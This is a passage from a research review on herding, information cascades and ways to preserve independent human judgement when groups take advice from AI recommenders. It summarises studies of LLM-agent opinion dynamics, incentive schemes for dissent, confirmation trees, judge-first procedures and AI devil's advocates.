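This limit is about 0.27 for β = 2 and about 0.43 for β = 3 (calculated for this reference). If the bias is above the limit, the group moves from any starting point to the side the bias favors. If it is below, a large enough opposing majority can last for a very long time.

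With Gemma 3 27B, groups of 50 agents overturned a large initial majority on one topic but usually kept it on another. On energy, groups ended up supporting renewables even when nearly all agents started out supporting fossil fuels. On gender self-identification against biological sex classification, evenly divided groups moved towards self-identification, but nearly all groups that began with 90% supporting biological sex classification continued to support it. More than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the limit for this model, compared with about 30% for the ChatGPT model.

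De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never changed their opinion, like Moscovici's consistent minority. On the gender question, 35 such agents were enough to change the opinion of a group of 50, and the change lasted after the researchers removed them. On energy, even 225 had no lasting effect. Persistent dissent can therefore change a group's opinion permanently, but only if the model's bias is weak enough. These questions have no agreed correct answer, so the same mechanism could correct a group's error or cause one.

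De Marzo and colleagues report that more advanced models follow the majority more closely, but the song experiment found less herding in more capable models. The difference may come from what the agents could see, since those in the opinion experiment had no information about the issue except other agents' views. Also, most of the models in that experiment that can reason before answering did so minimally or not at all.

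Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, studied groups whose task did have a correct answer. In each run, 32 copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, judged a claim about climate change over eight rounds while reading some of each other's messages. The main experiment used four false claims, and Fukushima set how many agents started with the correct answer.

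When 24 of the 32 agents started out correct, the correct side won only 28% to 45% of the runs. A majority vote before the discussion would have been right every time. Yet the model leaned slightly towards rejecting these claims when it had no messages to read.

The cause was the model's bias towards affirmative statements, which the agents' messages then amplified. In a larger set of claims, messages that called a claim true moved the model about 1.4 times as much as messages that called it false. Fukushima then negated the four false claims, making them true. The groups again converged on affirming the claims, and nearly all their agents ended up correct. On three other true claims, groups moved to the correct answer even when only one agent in eight started with it. The same bias explains these correct answers, so they are not evidence that dissent worked.

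Fukushima had expected groups to escape wrong answers if each agent read few enough messages. Reading less helped a little. As the average number of messages fell from about ten to about three, groups that started with few correct agents ended up wrong in 75% of runs instead of 98%. A lone dissent can also carry very little weight when an agent reads many messages. One message for the correct side shifted the log-odds by about 2.1 if it was the only one, but by about 0.23 if it was one of twelve.

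The bias towards affirmation is not universal. Fukushima did not detect it in a newer model with 70 billion parameters, but tested only individual agents of that model. Groups of another small model, Qwen3 8B, did not consistently follow the wording either, and the share of agents that had to start out correct for the group to end up correct varied greatly between claims. On one claim, every group ended up correct if at least 37.5% of its agents started out correct. On another, groups that started with 62.5% of their agents correct ended up correct at most 30% of the time.

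## Why do groups produce too little independent judgement?

Independent judgement is scarce because it mainly helps other people and leaves those who supply it worse off. In the running example, a reviewer who follows the recommender is right 85% of the time, while one who relies on a private signal alone is right 70% of the time, so each independent reviewer gives up 15 percentage points of accuracy. Rewards for dissent can make up for this loss, but they can also attract dissent that contains little or no information.

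### What an independent gives up

The sacrifice can be worthwhile for the group as a whole. Suppose some of 100 reviewers answer first, using only their private signals, and everyone else then weighs these answers against the recommendation. The group does best with 15 such independents. They are right 70% of the time and the other 85 reviewers about 97% of the time, so on an average question about 93 people are right instead of 85. (All figures for the reviewers in this section were calculated for this reference.)

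But none of the 15 independent reviewers gains by staying independent. If one switched to following, that reviewer would be right 96% of the time, so staying independent now lowers a reviewer's accuracy by 26 percentage points instead of 15. The first two volunteers would also lose accuracy without helping anyone, because the recommendation outweighs any two private signals. In a group of fewer than 19, there are too few followers for their gains to make up for the independents' losses.

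A recommender may also harm its users directly, by making them investigate less. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (Chen, Lin and Huang, 2026) models one person who sees AI advice, decides how much more information to gather, and then acts. The advice can lower the average quality of this person's decisions when the question has three or more possible answers, but never when it has only two, even if the person investigates less. In one example, someone must decide whether to treat a patient whose condition may be severe, mild or of a kind that treatment makes worse. Advice can make the decision-maker sure enough to skip tests that would have improved the decision.

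For yes-or-no questions like the reviewers', someone who reasons correctly therefore loses nothing on average by checking less after seeing the advice, but other people lose what they would have learned from those checks.

### Following pays until almost everyone does it

In *Phase coexistence in a forecasting game*, Curty and Marsili (2006) let each member of a large group choose to either search or herd, but not both, when forecasting a yes-or-no event. Searchers get a private signal and report it. Herders start with a random guess, pick some other members at random, who may also be herders, and keep switching to the majority forecast of that sample until nobody changes any more.

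Herding works well when few people do it. A herder who follows the majority of eleven independent searchers, each right 70% of the time, is right 92% of the time without doing any research. But as others notice this and stop searching, herders increasingly copy other herders.

Let *h* be the share of herders and *H* the accuracy they end up with. A randomly chosen member is then right with probability

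(1 − *h*)*q* + *hH*,

and *H* must equal the chance that most of a sample of such members are right. When *h* is small, only one value of *H* satisfies this condition. Above a critical share of herders, which is about 63% for samples of eleven and private signals with 70% accuracy (calculated for this reference), there are three. The group never settles on the middle value. It ends up either at the high one, where nearly all herders are right, or at the low one, where most are wrong, and chance differences in the initial guesses help decide which.

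Herding spreads as long as it is more accurate on average than searching, and the two become equally accurate only when almost everybody herds. By then, nearly all the herders are right or wrong together. If their average accuracy is 70%, nearly the whole group is wrong about 30% of the time, so even a million people are no more reliable than one of them judging alone.

The share of searchers at this point shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N*, where *N* is the size of the group. With the same accuracy and sample size as before, the paper's approximation gives about 26 searchers among 1,000 people and about 830 among 1,000,000. A majority vote among those 830 would almost never be wrong, but herders can't tell the searchers' signals from other herders' random guesses. The signals favour the correct answer by about 330 forecasts, while the guesses of nearly a million herders typically favour one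 answer or the other by roughly 1,000.

Larger samples don't solve this, because almost everyone gives the same forecast. If people differ in ability, the most accurate ones search and the others herd, which makes the group more reliable but still leaves it at risk of settling on the wrong forecast. In simulations, people who only tracked which strategy had worked better ended up in much the same situation. A follow-up by Veglio and Marsili (2007), *Stochastic analysis of an agent-based model*, analyses the role of chance more precisely and keeps the same account of the equilibrium. Curty and Marsili also compare a version of the game with data on financial analysts, whose earnings forecasts differed from the actual results five to ten times as much as from each other. Their simulations gave similar ratios.

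The game has no recommender, and adding one would help the group. If everyone could consult a system that is right 85% of the time, nobody would search on their own to be right 70% of the time, and the group's accuracy would rise from 70% to 85%. A recommender that ends independent judgement can therefore improve a group whose members would mostly have copied each other anyway. Comparing it with eleven people who each search independently overstates the harm if nobody would have done that work.

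### Rogers' paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers found a similar result, now known as Rogers' paradox, in a model of cultural evolution. Copying others takes less effort than learning for oneself, but being able to copy left the population no better off on average.

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) reproduces the paradox with 1,000 simulated people in a world where the best behaviour has a 1% chance of changing at each step. People who have adopted the best behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving each step, and the others have an 85% chance. Learning for oneself carries a small penalty and succeeds about 63% of the time once that penalty is included. Copying a random person carries no penalty and almost always works if that person is up to date. Newcomers inherit the survivors' learning strategies.

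When most people learn for themselves, there is plenty of current knowledge to copy, so copiers do well and multiply. As they multiply, fewer people notice when the world changes, and copiers more often pick up outdated behaviour. Their advantage shrinks until they do no better than people who learn for themselves. The population's average success is then 0.58, the same as if nobody could copy.

Collins and colleagues then added an AI system that anyone can consult without penalty. At each step, it adopts the population's average state of knowledge, much as language models learn from what people have written. Average success stayed the same, even when they increased the penalty for copying other people or made copying less reliable, which made the AI relatively more attractive.

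Blocking access to the AI whenever it was expected to do worse than individual learning greatly reduced reliance on it, again without changing the average. It did help to let people consult the AI and then, if its answer was wrong, learn for themselves. If the AI is right 58% of the time and individual learning succeeds 63% of the time, someone who does this succeeds about 84% of the time (calculated from the paper's formula). But this assumes that people can recognise a wrong answer, and a reviewer whose private signal conflicts with a recommendation knows only that one of them is wrong.

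An AI that learns about the world itself can also raise the average if it usually learns correctly. But in one simulation, the population did worse when consulting the AI eroded people's own skills than when it didn't. Each use reduced a person's chance of learning independently by a tenth, so seven uses cut it by about half. The population recovered if people could also learn from each other, even though this took more effort, because they gradually moved away from the AI.

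Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report in *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* that they resolve a variant of the paradox by guiding agents towards the most worthwhile learning strategies. This coordinates a choice that individuals would otherwise make only for their own benefit.

### Paying people to be right when others are wrong

One response is to pay people for independent judgement. *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence* (Mann and Helbing, 2016) compares three ways of doing so. In its model, many factors of unequal importance together determine a yes-or-no outcome. Each person looks at one factor and votes based on it, and people gradually imitate those who earn more.

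With a fixed reward for every correct vote, almost everyone ends up looking at the most important factor. If there are 10,000 factors, the group is then right only about 51% of the time (calculated for this reference). Splitting a fixed prize among all correct voters, roughly as a prediction market does, spreads attention over the most important tenth of the factors and raises accuracy to about 65%. The group would reach 80% if it divided its attention equally among all the factors.

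The third scheme pays only people who are right when fewer than half of the others are. Under these minority rewards, the attention each factor gets becomes proportional to its importance, and the group is right nearly 100% of the time. If the majority is about to get some combination of factors wrong, people can profit by looking at the neglected factors, and they switch to those until the majority is right. The scheme works only if the correct answer eventually becomes known and there are many more people than factors.

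A shared recommender weakens the case for minority rewards. If ten reviewers follow the recommendation, the eleventh earns nothing by copying it. Acting on the private signal earns the reward on 10.5% of questions, but contradicting the recommendation every time earns it on 15%. The scheme would attract contrarians faster than people who use their own judgement, and when people choose in turn, contrarians make genuine dissent less informative.

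Smith and colleagues derive a different reward in their model of sequential choice, where an optimal mechanism pays people whom the next person copies. Financial markets offer neither reward. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) notes that traders can profit by acting early on news that would soon become public anyway, which has little social value. Discovering something that would otherwise stay hidden is more useful, but according to the paper, no current market mechanism aligns private profit with that usefulness.

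### How large should a reward for dissent be?

In *Contrarian Incentives and Costly Social Learning*, Ivanik and Lukyanov (2026) study people who choose in turn and can buy a private signal before choosing. A correct choice is worth 1, and each person loses *k* times the share of predecessors who made the same choice, which amounts to a premium for unpopular choices.

In the main example, a signal costs 0.05 and is right two thirds of the time, like a draw from the urn. Without a premium, the first person buys a signal and nobody else does. If the second person bought one that contradicted the first, the evidence would be tied, so the purchase couldn't improve that person's own choice, though it would help people later in the line. Because nobody else buys a signal, everyone is wrong a third of the time, compared with a fifth in the urn class, where draws are free.

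A premium can restart the search for information. As people copy each other, their shared choice becomes more popular and so less attractive. Eventually someone is so close to indifferent between the options that a signal could change their choice, so they buy one. The table shows what happens as the premium increases. The long-run accuracy of choices in the last two rows was calculated from the paper's formula.

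| Strength of premium, *k* | Signals bought on average | Chance that the final belief favours the wrong answer | Correct choices in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.11 | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| 0.11 to 0.46 | 3.6 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.46 to 0.735 | 7 | 11% | 89% |
| 0.735 to 0.88 | 10.6 | 6% | 94% |
| 1 | 10.6 | 6% | 89% |
| 2 | 10.6 | 6% | 69% |

Up to a point, stronger incentives lead people to buy more signals and form better beliefs. Beyond that point, the signal isn't worth its price, no matter how popular the current choice becomes. Above about 0.88, the premium only makes some people choose the answer they believe is wrong.

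How the group measures popularity also matters. In another example, with *k* = 1 and signals of adjustable quality, beliefs converge on the truth if popularity covers the whole history. If the latest choice makes up four fifths of the popularity score, the first choice changes the score so much that nobody after the first person acquires any information. People then keep disagreeing without new evidence, alternating between the two answers forever and being right half of the time.

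A premium of this kind works only within a certain range for the reviewers, whose private signals are free. Suppose everyone so far has followed the recommendation. A reviewer whose signal conflicts with it gives the recommendation a 71% chance of being right and the other answer 29%, so this reviewer will dissent only if the premium is above 0.42. A reviewer whose signal agrees with the recommendation puts the chances at 93% and 7%. If the premium is above 0.86, this reviewer also gains by dissenting, so dissent reveals nothing about the signal.

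### Dissent for the sake of reputation

Some people already have a private reason to dissent, because following an algorithm can make them look dispensable. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models a worker who is either more or less accurate than the firm's algorithm, and only the worker knows which. The manager sees the algorithm's forecast, the worker's forecast and the outcome. The firm would do best if skilled workers used their own judgement and unskilled ones copied the algorithm. But then only skilled workers would override it, so the manager would take any override as proof of skill, and unskilled workers would start overriding it too.

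In the resulting equilibrium, unskilled workers sometimes override the algorithm even though they know it is more accurate than they are. In Weitzner's example, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, skilled workers 62% and unskilled workers 55%. When their own signal conflicts with the algorithm, unskilled workers follow the algorithm only about 1.5% of the time. Workers' forecasts are then right 58.5% of the time on average, so the firm would do better to use the algorithm alone.

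Such dissent is less informative than it seems. If only skilled workers dissented, their overrides would be right 52% of the time, so an observer should side with them. Because unskilled workers also dissent, overrides are right only 48.5% of the time, so the observer should side with the algorithm (both percentages calculated for this reference).

The observer's mistake is understandable, since lone dissenters sometimes know more than others. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of a local who refuses to enter a restaurant that two tourists have just chosen. The next person should copy the local, whose refusal is itself a sign of knowing the place. Workers who want to look skilled benefit when observers likewise take their dissent as a sign of knowledge.

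In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) tested whether people in a real workplace follow algorithms less when others can see them doing so. Almog hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with AI recommendations, and the best-rated workers could win a second, better-paid job. Some workers knew that the evaluator would see only their accuracy, and others that the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

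Workers whose switching was visible changed their answer to match the AI in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% for the others. They were also less accurate, at 76.4% compared with 79.1%. They spent slightly longer on their first answers, but these were no more accurate, and they didn't become better at choosing when to switch. They switched less even though they knew the evaluator had been told to judge expected accuracy on the same task with the same AI assistance.

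The workers' fears were realistic. Almog later asked returning workers to rate each other, with pay that depended on picking accurate partners. They penalised a worker slightly more for switching to the AI's answer three extra times than for getting one answer wrong. In Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), people relied less on the AI and performed worse when they were observed, even without career consequences.

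These workers, unlike contrarians, kept answers they had reached themselves. Their reluctance to switch lowered their accuracy but left more private signals for a group to use. Almog measured only individual accuracy, so it is unknown whether a group would have gained.

### When unchecked use becomes normal

Seeing others rely on AI without checking it may have the opposite effect. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulated 400 people who repeatedly solved a task alone, accepted an AI answer unchecked, or checked it first. They learned from experience how good the AI was, but those who didn't check its answers got a noisier and more favourable impression of it.

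With a weak AI and hard tasks, people checked its answers 29% of the time when their neighbours' behaviour had no direct influence on them. Biswas then made using answers unchecked more appealing the more neighbours had just done so. At the strongest setting, people checked 0.2% of the time, and a measure of overreliance that weights unchecked use by how wrong the answers were rose from 0.30 to 0.52. The change was gradual, so it might be hard to notice in practice.

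Learning from other people's experience with the AI alone made opinions of it more alike but left average overreliance unchanged. The decline came from the assumption that unchecked use is more attractive when others do it. Biswas chose the strength of this effect instead of measuring it, so the simulation describes a possible mechanism but doesn't estimate how common it is.

### When followers' answers train the recommender

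Followers can also make the recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a developer uses reviewers' answers to judge its accuracy. If all the reviewers follow it, their answers always match its own, so a system that is right 85% of the time looks perfect. Even if one reviewer in ten judges independently, the agreement is about 96%.

In the feedback model of Acemoglu and colleagues, an AI repeatedly learns from people's beliefs and influences them in turn. Whether this moves the group closer to the truth depends on whose beliefs the AI learns from. One example is a population in which the majority is twice as large as the minority and people are five times as likely to be connected within their group as across groups. If all initial private signals counted equally, the majority's would make up 67% of the final shared belief. Without AI, they make up 76%, because the minority hears more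 from the majority than the majority hears from the minority.

Now suppose that everyone gives the AI a weight of 30% and that the AI moves halfway towards current beliefs at each step. If its training data represent the two groups equally, the majority's share of the final belief falls to 61%, which is closer to 67% than before. If 90% of the training weight is on the majority, the share rises to 84%, and the distance from the benchmark nearly doubles. (These figures and the 76% were calculated from the paper's formulas.)

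More generally, if the majority is π times as large as the minority and everyone relies equally on the AI, feedback always widens the gap when the majority's training weight exceeds

π² / (π² + 1).

This limit is 80% in the example. Above it, the gap also grows as the two groups become more segregated. Giving the minority extra weight isn't a reliable remedy. When people rely on the AI only a little, the extra weight helps if segregation is moderate, but it overcorrects when the groups are well mixed and fails when they hardly interact.

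Slow updating is safer because the AI retains more of what people believed before they influenced each other. A system that updates quickly can still improve beliefs in some cases if its designers know the network exactly, but they usually don't. Separate systems, each trained on people with first-hand knowledge of its topic, avoid much of the distortion. In the model, they improve beliefs on every topic, and replacing them with a single global system makes beliefs worse on at least one topic.

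People in this model receive their private signals without effort, so the AI can distort existing knowledge but can't discourage anyone from acquiring more. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) examines the hypothesis that AI does both. When a person works to understand something, they improve their own decision and also add to the general knowledge that others, including AI systems, draw on. AI advice replaces only the benefit to the person's own decision. More accurate advice therefore gives people less reason to make the effort, which leaves less new knowledge to keep the advice accurate.

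## Which procedures protect independent judgement, and at what cost?

In the best-supported procedure, people and an AI system judge separately, and both answers count towards the decision. Decisions made this way are more accurate overall than those made with ordinary AI advice, but the procedure needs extra people and corrects fewer of the AI's errors. Asking people to judge before they see the advice does little by itself if they can change their answer afterwards.

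| Procedure | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate human and AI answers, with a second person for disagreements | Advice cannot influence either person | A second person in 20–49% of cases | Recalculation of ten existing datasets |
| Judging before seeing advice | Records an unaided first answer | An extra step in each decision | Randomised experiments with mixed results |
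| Different advice for different people | Spreads the recommender's errors | Many recommenders with separate errors | Simulations |
| Expert review when agreement is slow | Adds reliable evidence in doubtful cases | Expert time | Simulations |
| Appointed devil's advocate | Adds counterarguments | Time and attention | Experiments and interviews |
| Second opinion beside the advice | Adds another view | More rejection of good advice | Randomised experiments |
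| Shielded groups | Hides other people's choices from some members | Less informed choices for those members | Mathematical proofs |

### Separate answers and a tie-breaker

Usually, an AI system recommends an answer and a person accepts or rejects it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the *hybrid confirmation tree*, in which a person and an AI system judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. On a yes-or-no question, the result is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the AI, but the second person judges only the disputed cases.

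The comparison covers ten existing datasets, with 41,809 judgements by 1,229 people on 3,220 cases. In four datasets, doctors diagnosed skin lesions or growths found during colonoscopies. In the others, people judged whether videos were deepfakes, headlines were true, hotel reviews were genuine, book or beer reviews were positive, or offenders would be rearrested. For each case, Berger and colleagues worked out what the tree would have decided for every pair of people who had judged it without advice. They compared these decisions with those of people who had received advice.

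The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The pooled advantage was 4.45 points (95% interval 3.7 to 5.3), although the estimates for four datasets were too uncertain to rule out zero advantage. The comparison favours the tree because each advised person worked alone, while the tree used 1.2 to 1.5 people per case. A stricter test would also give each advised person a colleague.

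The tree was 10.4 points more accurate than ordinary advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. It was more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. In this report's terms, the tree improved preservation and worsened correction, which is surprising for a procedure designed to keep human judgement independent. The table shows how the two procedures resolved disagreements.

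| | AI right, first person wrong | AI wrong, first person right |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| Right in the end with ordinary advice | 34% | 80% |
| Right in the end with the tree | 71% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their own answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. This protected them from bad advice but wasted good advice. The tree lacks this protection because the tie-breaker can overrule a first person who is correct. When the first person was right and the AI was wrong, tie-breakers were also wrong more than half the time, so people and AI apparently tended to find the same cases difficult. The tree gains about 7.8 points in the table's first column and loses about 4.3 in the second (calculated for this reference from the table's figures).

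If all errors are independent, the tree preserves a correct AI answer with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)² and corrects a wrong one with probability *q*². For reviewers who are right 70% of the time and a recommender that is right 85% of the time, preservation is 91%, correction is 49% and overall accuracy is 84.7%. A reviewer who reacted to contrary advice as the people in these datasets did would be right only 76.6% of the time, with 80% preservation and 56% correction. (These figures were calculated for this reference from the paper's formulas.)

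But a reviewer who copied the recommender would be right 85% of the time. When people are 70% accurate, the tree is more accurate than the AI alone only if the AI's accuracy is below 84.5%. A long line of reviewers has the same break-even point.

The hotel reviews are a case far beyond that point. People could barely tell genuine reviews from fake ones (51% accuracy), while the AI was right 87% of the time. By the formula, the tree would be right about 70% of the time, far less often than the AI. It still beat ordinary advice in this dataset, because people ignored so much of the advice. But participants in the original study who received the advice and were also told how accurate the AI was did about six points better than the tree.

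That was one of 16 conditions in which people saw explanations or other information about the AI. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three, all involving hotel reviews. Explaining the AI's answers therefore seldom made up for the weaknesses of ordinary advice.

The tree's benefit depends heavily on who breaks ties. Berger and colleagues sorted people by their unaided accuracy in the five datasets where the same people had judged with and without advice. With a tie-breaker from the top third, the tree beat ordinary advice by 17 points for the least accurate people and 5.6 points for the most accurate. With a tie-breaker from the bottom third, it did one to three points worse than ordinary advice. Berger and colleagues therefore suggest reserving senior staff for disputed cases. In the reviewers' example, a tie-breaker with 90% accuracy would raise the tree's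 accuracy from 84.7% to 91.9% and be needed on 36% of questions (calculated for this reference).

Nobody in these datasets worked within a tree. A real tie-breaker would know that the case was disputed, and might guess which side the AI had taken. The first person might also take less care, knowing that a colleague would deal with disagreements.

### Judging before seeing the advice

A less demanding procedure asks people for their own judgement first, then shows them the advice and lets them revise. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this order in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*. Participants read witness statements and judged how likely a defendant was to be guilty. They also saw a fictitious AI system's assessment, which contradicted the statements in a third of the cases. One group confirmed or changed the AI's assessment before giving their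 own judgement. The other group gave their own judgement first, then confirmed or changed the AI's assessment.

In the first experiment, 150 people judged three cases, and the AI was wrong about the last one. On that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the AI's assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. This advantage mostly disappeared once the judge-first group saw the wrong assessment. When they had to confirm or change their answers, only 43% were right, which was not reliably different from the 34% in the other group.

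Only 25 of the 150 participants gave the AI's wrong answer at that step. Another 67 (calculated from the paper's counts) gave neither the AI's answer nor the right one, so they must have chosen the "medium" probability of guilt. Wrong advice can also make people abandon a correct answer for a non-committal one, so counting only the people who accept the advice understates the harm.

The second experiment had 260 participants and nine cases, three of them with wrong AI assessments. Among people who saw the AI's assessment first, 24.2% accepted at least one of the wrong ones, compared with 21.1% of those who judged first. The difference was not significant (p = 0.545), but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to +13 percentage points (calculated for this reference), so a moderate benefit of judging first remains possible. Similar shares of the two groups, 29.5% and 31.3%, got all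 three cases right with the AI's assessment in front of them.

Judging before seeing the wrong assessment again protected people's first answers. When the statements pointed to innocence, people who hadn't seen the assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100 on average, while people who had seen it said 28. When the statements pointed to guilt, the averages were 80 for those who hadn't seen it and 71 for those who had.

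A group can therefore benefit from having people judge before they see the advice if it records and counts their first answers. If it keeps only the final answers, the advice may already have erased much of the benefit. Agudo and colleagues similarly suggest letting people judge first, using the AI for a second opinion, and having another person or a committee examine disagreements. This procedure resembles the confirmation tree.

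Other experiments had mixed results. In one that Agudo and colleagues describe, people chose ingredients to replace in meals and accepted wrong AI advice less often if they had made their own choice first. Lu and colleagues' 2022 experiments on news stories found no clear effect of timing on final accuracy. Workplaces may differ from these experiments. Agudo and colleagues cite a report that officials in Catalonia disagree with RisCanvi, a system that assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time. These officials see the system's assessment first and then confirm or change it.

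### Different advice for different people

A platform could also give each person a separately produced recommendation, so that one mistake does not reach everyone. Lu and colleagues simulated this in their cascade model with lines of 60 people, each with 70% private accuracy. In one version, everyone gave an 85% accurate recommender two and a half times its proper weight. The group never corrected an error when the recommendation was shared. With independent recommendations of the same accuracy, correction rose to about 97% and preservation stayed at nearly 100%.

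When each person receives a separate recommendation, even those who copy theirs provide new evidence, because their choices reveal what it was. Later members can learn from these choices before a cascade begins. In the earlier mixed crowd of people who overweighted or underweighted the advice, overall accuracy rose from 85% to 99%. With a recommender that was right only 60% of the time, it rose from 77% to 88%. Overall accuracy is easier to interpret here than correction, because the group no longer has a single recommendation to correct.

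Independent recommendations spread mistakes across questions but don't reduce their total number. A shared recommender with 85% accuracy gives wrong advice to all 60 people on 15% of questions, whereas equally accurate separate ones give wrong advice to about nine people on each question. A platform would therefore have to label the same story "true" for some readers and "false" for others, and readers who compared labels might stop trusting any of them.

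Current models also probably could not supply 60 independent recommendations. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, as in Kohli's panel of nine models, 60 recommendations would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones (calculated for this reference). Asking one model 60 times would probably be worse, because all its answers would be affected by the same gaps in its training data. The simulated gains are therefore an upper limit for a platform that relies on similar models.

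Cascades can form even when people's signals are fully separate, as the urn class showed. *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) models a system that controls how accurate each person's private signal is.

A system designed to help people choose correctly can pay for more accurate signals when these are most useful. But Arghal and colleagues find that a system designed to promote a particular outcome sometimes does best by making some signals less accurate. Personalised advice may therefore reduce shared errors while giving its supplier a new way to steer the group.

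### Expert review when agreement is slow

Lu and colleagues also simulated their proposal to treat slow agreement as a warning. In the simulation, the platform calls in an expert, who is always right, whenever agreement takes longer than a set limit. For people who hadn't deferred to the AI from the start, this raised preservation from about 89% to nearly 100% and correction from 62% to about 70%.

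The procedure failed where trust in the AI was highest. If everyone follows the recommendation immediately, agreement is never slow, so the platform never calls the expert and correction stays at zero. In the mixed crowd with the 85% recommender, the platform called the expert in 13% of simulated groups, and correction rose only from 19% to 31%.

Reviewing randomly chosen groups would have worked almost as well as the slow-agreement rule. If an expert checked a random 13% of groups and corrected every error in them, correction would reach about 30%. Random checks would also catch 13% of the errors in a crowd that always followed the AI, where the slow-agreement rule catches none. (Both figures were calculated for this reference.) Both methods take the same amount of expert time, so random checks seem safer unless a platform knows that its users still rely on their own judgement.

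### Can someone dissent on demand?

A *devil's advocate* is a person or system assigned to argue against the favoured answer. The objection itself, like a contrarian's dissent, is not evidence about whether the answer is correct. Any benefit must come from the arguments, or from the support they give to members who already had doubts.

Role-played dissent appears to work less well than sincere dissent. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues reported that people came up with more and better solutions when a dissenter really held the minority view than when someone played that part. A year later, Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking only for information that supported their preference. A sincere dissenter has presumably seen or concluded something that the others haven't, which gives the others a reason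 to reconsider.

Language models can play devil's advocate without the fatigue or reputational risk that people face in the role. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues tested such devil's advocates in a randomised experiment with groups that received AI recommendations. Some challenged the recommendation, and others challenged the group's majority. The experiment suggested that groups could rely on the AI more appropriately when the devil's advocate challenged the recommendation. Most versions did not make the task feel like much more work.

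*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an AI facilitator for groups choosing among job applicants. The facilitator is instructed to identify the group's current favourite, pick a rival and argue for that rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts. Its dissent differs from an independent member's because it will argue for a rival even when the group has already found the best applicant. Its objection can help if it draws attention to neglected facts, but counting it as a vote would be a mistake.

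An AI system can also pass on dissent that a person is reluctant to voice. *Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) proposes an AI-mediated devil's advocate for this purpose, and *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares two designs against an ordinary group chat. In one, the system writes its own rebuttals to the majority. In the other, the minority member can also privately send counterarguments to the system, which rephrases them and includes them in its messages.

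The second design brings a real private signal into the discussion and protects the person who holds it. But if the others can't tell a colleague's objection from a routine one written by the AI, they have no reason to give the colleague's extra weight. They can still judge the argument itself, so this design should work better when the dissenter can offer a checkable fact than when they have only an impression.

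In interviews reported in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member said that the AI devil's advocate made them feel less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another member thought that deciding without the AI would save energy if the outcome was going to be the same. Feeling less alone may help people to speak up, as Asch's experiments suggest, but these interviews don't show that the groups decided more accurately.

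### A second opinion, always or on request

A second opinion can come from a person or another AI system and, unlike a devil's advocate, may agree with the first recommendation. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports three randomised experiments with people who received AI advice. When participants always saw a second opinion next to the recommendation, they relied less on wrong advice but also rejected more correct advice. Tsuchiya and Baba found the same trade-off with panels of AI advisers. The second opinions also slowed decisions.

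In the third experiment, 336 people judged the sentiment of texts and could ask for a second opinion. Across all participants, the trade-off remained, though the option no longer slowed them down. But those who asked at least once followed wrong advice less often than comparable people without the option, and did not reject correct advice more often. This happened only when the second opinions agreed with the AI relatively often.

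One possible reason is that constant disagreement makes people lose confidence in the AI even when it is right. The result is also weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups, since people who ask for another opinion may already be more careful. A platform that offers second opinions on request should therefore not expect the same benefit for users who never ask.

### Keeping some people from seeing the crowd

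A platform can temporarily hide other people's choices from some members instead of adding dissent. *Incentivizing Exploration with Selective Data Disclosure* (Immorlica, Mao and colleagues, 2018) analyses this approach for people who choose in turn between options with unknown success rates, such as restaurants, and then report how their choice turned out. This is meant to prevent the failure in Hedden and Raghavan's simulation, where an early run of bad luck could make everyone abandon the better option.

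In the simplest design, the platform divides the early members into many small groups, and each person sees only the earlier reports from their own group. A restaurant may by chance disappoint its first visitors in one group and please those in another, so across enough groups, people try every option many times without anyone asking them to experiment. Later members see all the reports and can pick the option with the best record.

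Before any reports exist, the platform decides whose reports each person will see, so it can't select the ones that favour a particular restaurant. Each person also sees everything that the people in their record had seen. They can therefore take the record at face value, without guessing what hidden information led others to their choices.

Immorlica and colleagues measure regret, the total success a group loses compared with everyone choosing the best option from the start. For a group of *T* people, regret in the simplest design grows roughly as *T*^(2/3), so regret per person shrinks as the group grows. The design is wasteful because it fixes the amount of exploration in advance. The early groups keep trying an option even when it is obviously bad, and they may not try two similar options often enough to tell which is better.

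A more elaborate design for two options adds a middle stage, in which each set of new members sees the reports from only some of the early groups. If one option is much better, all of them can see this and choose it. If the options are close, chance makes each look better in some of the records, so different members try different options, which adds evidence where it is needed. Regret then grows roughly as *T*^(4/7). With more stages and carefully overlapping records, it grows roughly as the square root of *T*, which is about the best any method can guarantee.

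For a million people, these rates correspond to average losses of about 1, 0.3 and 0.1 percentage points in each person's chance of success. These figures are this report's own calculation. They leave out constants and logarithmic factors that could be large, so they are useful only for comparing the designs.

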